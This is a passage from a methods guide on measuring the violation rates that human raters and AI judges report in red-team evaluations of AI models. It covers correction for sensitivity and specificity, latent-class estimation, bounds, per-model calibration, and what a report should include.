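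When there are very few reference labels, another option is to estimate the violation rate, Se and Sp together while keeping Se and Sp within ranges that the reference labels support. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%.

Rogan-Gladen is still the right choice when the calibration sample has a different share of violations from the responses behind the published rate. If the experts had labelled a set in which half the responses were violations, they would have upheld about 93% of the same raters' flags. Applying that share to the flags on the model's own responses would greatly overstate the violation rate. Rogan-Gladen uses Se and Sp, which can stay the same when violations become more common, and Lee and colleagues found that it was the only method that remained unbiased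 in simulations of this kind. However, the violations added to the calibration sample must be as hard to recognise as the model's own.

### From an AI judge to a human panel

The correction, the interval and the advice on sampling also apply to a human panel, because the algebra is the same whether a person or a model assigns the labels. However, some of the assumptions behind them do not hold for a human panel.

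Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. Checking a human panel requires a more reliable source of labels, usually experts who examine each case at length, and even they make mistakes. If the experts miss the same violations as the raters, Se will look too high and the corrected rate will be too low. The experts should label separately before resolving their disagreements, and the team should publish how often they disagreed.

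An AI judge can label a million responses cheaply, and a team can reasonably treat its error rates as fixed as long as nobody changes the model or its instructions. Labels from a human panel cost more, and the panel's error rates change as people learn, tire or leave. The calibration responses should therefore come from the same weeks as the rest. They should also go through the ordinary queue, so that raters cannot tell which ones the experts will check. A team can test a new AI judge on an old calibration set, but reusing the set with a human panel is less reliable because raters may remember the responses or have discussed the answers.

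The Se and Sp in the correction apply to the whole labeling procedure, including how the team assigns responses to raters and combines their labels. If the published rate uses a majority of three labels, the team has to estimate Se and Sp by comparing the majority verdicts with the experts' labels, because single raters will have a different Se and Sp.

### When the raters flag nothing

No correction can recover violations from labels that contain no flags. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, an automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations, although a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. When q is zero, the numerator of the correction is Sp − 1, so the estimate cannot be above zero.

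In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not respond to them because it was built to respond only to technical failures and a few fixed checks. A red team could have the same problem if its labelling form has no category for the harm its raters are seeing.

To correct for this, experts can read a random sample of the passed responses. If they find no violations in 300, the true rate among passed responses is probably below 1%, since 3 divided by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper limit.

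### Estimating without reference labels

Teams that cannot get reference labels have only their raters' pattern of agreement. With three raters, that pattern is just enough to estimate the true rate and each rater's Se and Sp. Models that do this, such as Dawid and Skene's, are called latent-class models because they treat the true status of each response as hidden.

If the raters' errors are unrelated, the solution comes from two relations that Ameur and colleagues set out:

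c₁₂ = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃

Here c₁₂ is the covariance between the first two raters' labels, which is the share of responses that both flag minus the product of their flag rates. T is the equivalent for three raters, the average product of their labels' deviations from their own flag rates. Squaring T and dividing by the three covariances cancels every J:

T² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p))

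The left side comes from the labels alone, and the right side depends only on p. Suppose that out of 1,000 responses, all three raters flag 34, exactly two flag 51, exactly one flags 141 and nobody flags 774, with the disagreements spread evenly among the raters. The left side is then about 7, which gives a true rate, p, of about 10%. The raters' Se and Sp are about 0.70 and 0.95.

The equation has a second solution, about 90%, in which the labels "violation" and "harmless" are reversed. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) calls this label swapping. To rule out the second solution, the team has to assume that its raters do better than chance.

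The assumption of unrelated errors is much riskier. If three raters came from the earlier team with the blind spot, each would catch only 40% of violations. The model would then estimate a violation rate of 7.9% instead of the true 20%, and a sensitivity of about 0.95 instead of 0.40. It would still fit the labels perfectly.

The team cannot test the assumption with only three raters' labels, so it has to judge it from what it knows about the raters. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are likely to make related errors, based on how the tests work. For a red team, that would mean asking which raters trained together or share expertise.

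Using even a few reference labels is safer than relying on a latent-class model alone. When Ameur and colleagues made the errors of three simulated judges increasingly related, the average error of the latent-class estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. An estimate that used human labels on a random 10% of cases stayed within 1 point. Ameur and colleagues recommend the random audit as the default and the latent-class model as a supplementary check.

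#### Reporting a range

If a team has no reference labels and cannot defend the assumption of unrelated errors, it should report a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that without some outside limit on the raters' errors, the labels are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%. If the team can defend a minimum sensitivity a and a minimum specificity b, the true rate lies in this range:

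(q + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ q/a

The lower end of the range assumes that raters catch every violation but raise as many false alarms as the minimum specificity, b, allows. The upper end assumes that they raise no false alarms but miss as many violations as the minimum sensitivity, a, allows. With a reported rate of 11.5%, a minimum sensitivity of 0.60 and a minimum specificity of 0.93, the range is 4.8% to 19.2%. If the team can justify a minimum specificity of only 0.90, the lower end falls to 1.7%.

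Unlike the odds bound, this range holds however closely the raters' errors are related. But it depends on the two minimums being correct, so the team has to state where it got them. They could come from an expert check of a similar model's responses.

### Several models need several corrections

Se and Sp can differ between models, so correcting every model's rate with values measured on one can exaggerate differences between them. Suppose two models both have a true violation rate of 10% and raters catch 70% of the violations from each. Specificity is 0.95 on the first model and 0.98 on the second, perhaps because the second gives plainer answers. The reported rates are 11.5% and 8.8%. If the team corrects both with the first model's error rates, it gets 10.0% and 5.8%. Dividing by J has widened the false gap between the models from 2.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

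Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether they were right. J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
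|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, one calibration each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ gave the right direction but overestimated the difference. When J is this low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a more favourable estimator.

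A judge's accuracy can also vary with how a model behaves. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents that browse the web, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest sessions but 18% to 48% in the longest. Human raters could also be less accurate on a model that draws red-teamers into longer chats.

Fiedler suggests comparing J between models and checking whether the interval for the difference includes zero. This check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. With 360 harmless responses per model in the calibration samples, the interval for a difference in specificity extends about three percentage points on either side of the estimate. As the first example showed, a difference of that size can move a corrected rate by four points. Drawing a separate calibration sample for each model is safer. A team that can draw a sample for only one model should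 correct that model's rate and give a range for the others.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a published violation rate:

- the written criterion, and any changes to it during labelling
- the unit, the number of responses per model, and how many came from the same chat or prompt
- how many responses had two or more independent labels, and how the team chose them
- who the raters were, how they trained, whether they wrote any of the attacks, and what contact they had about cases
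- alpha for each model with its interval, and the counts behind it
- each rater's flag rate
- the rule for combining labels, and the average of the raters' own rates if the rule gives a different figure
- the raw and corrected rates with their intervals, the method of correction, and the source and size of the calibration sample, or a range and its assumptions if no correction was possible

For the example in this section, with a second label on 800 of the responses, the report could read:

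> Red-teamers sent 2,400 prompts to one model and collected one response to each. A violation is a response that breaks the attached policy, which did not change during labelling. Three raters who had written none of the prompts learned the policy from the written text, and each labelled 800 randomly assigned responses. They shared an office but did not discuss cases or see each other's labels. They flagged 10.6%, 11.5% and 12.4% of their responses, which gives a raw violation rate of 11.5% (95% interval 10.2% to 12.8%). A second rater labelled a random 800 of the responses. Both raters flagged 41, one flagged 102 and neither flagged 657, so alpha was 0.37 (0.28 to 0.47) and agreement on "violation" was 45%. The violation rate uses only the first label on each response. Two outside experts labelled a random 400 responses without seeing the raters' labels, disagreed on nine and settled those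 by discussion. They upheld 28 of 46 flags and found 12 violations among the 354 responses the raters had passed, so the raters' sensitivity was 0.70 (0.55 to 0.82) and their specificity was 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97). Combining the raters' and experts' labels gives a corrected rate of 10.0% (7.6% to 12.4%). These error rates apply only to this model.
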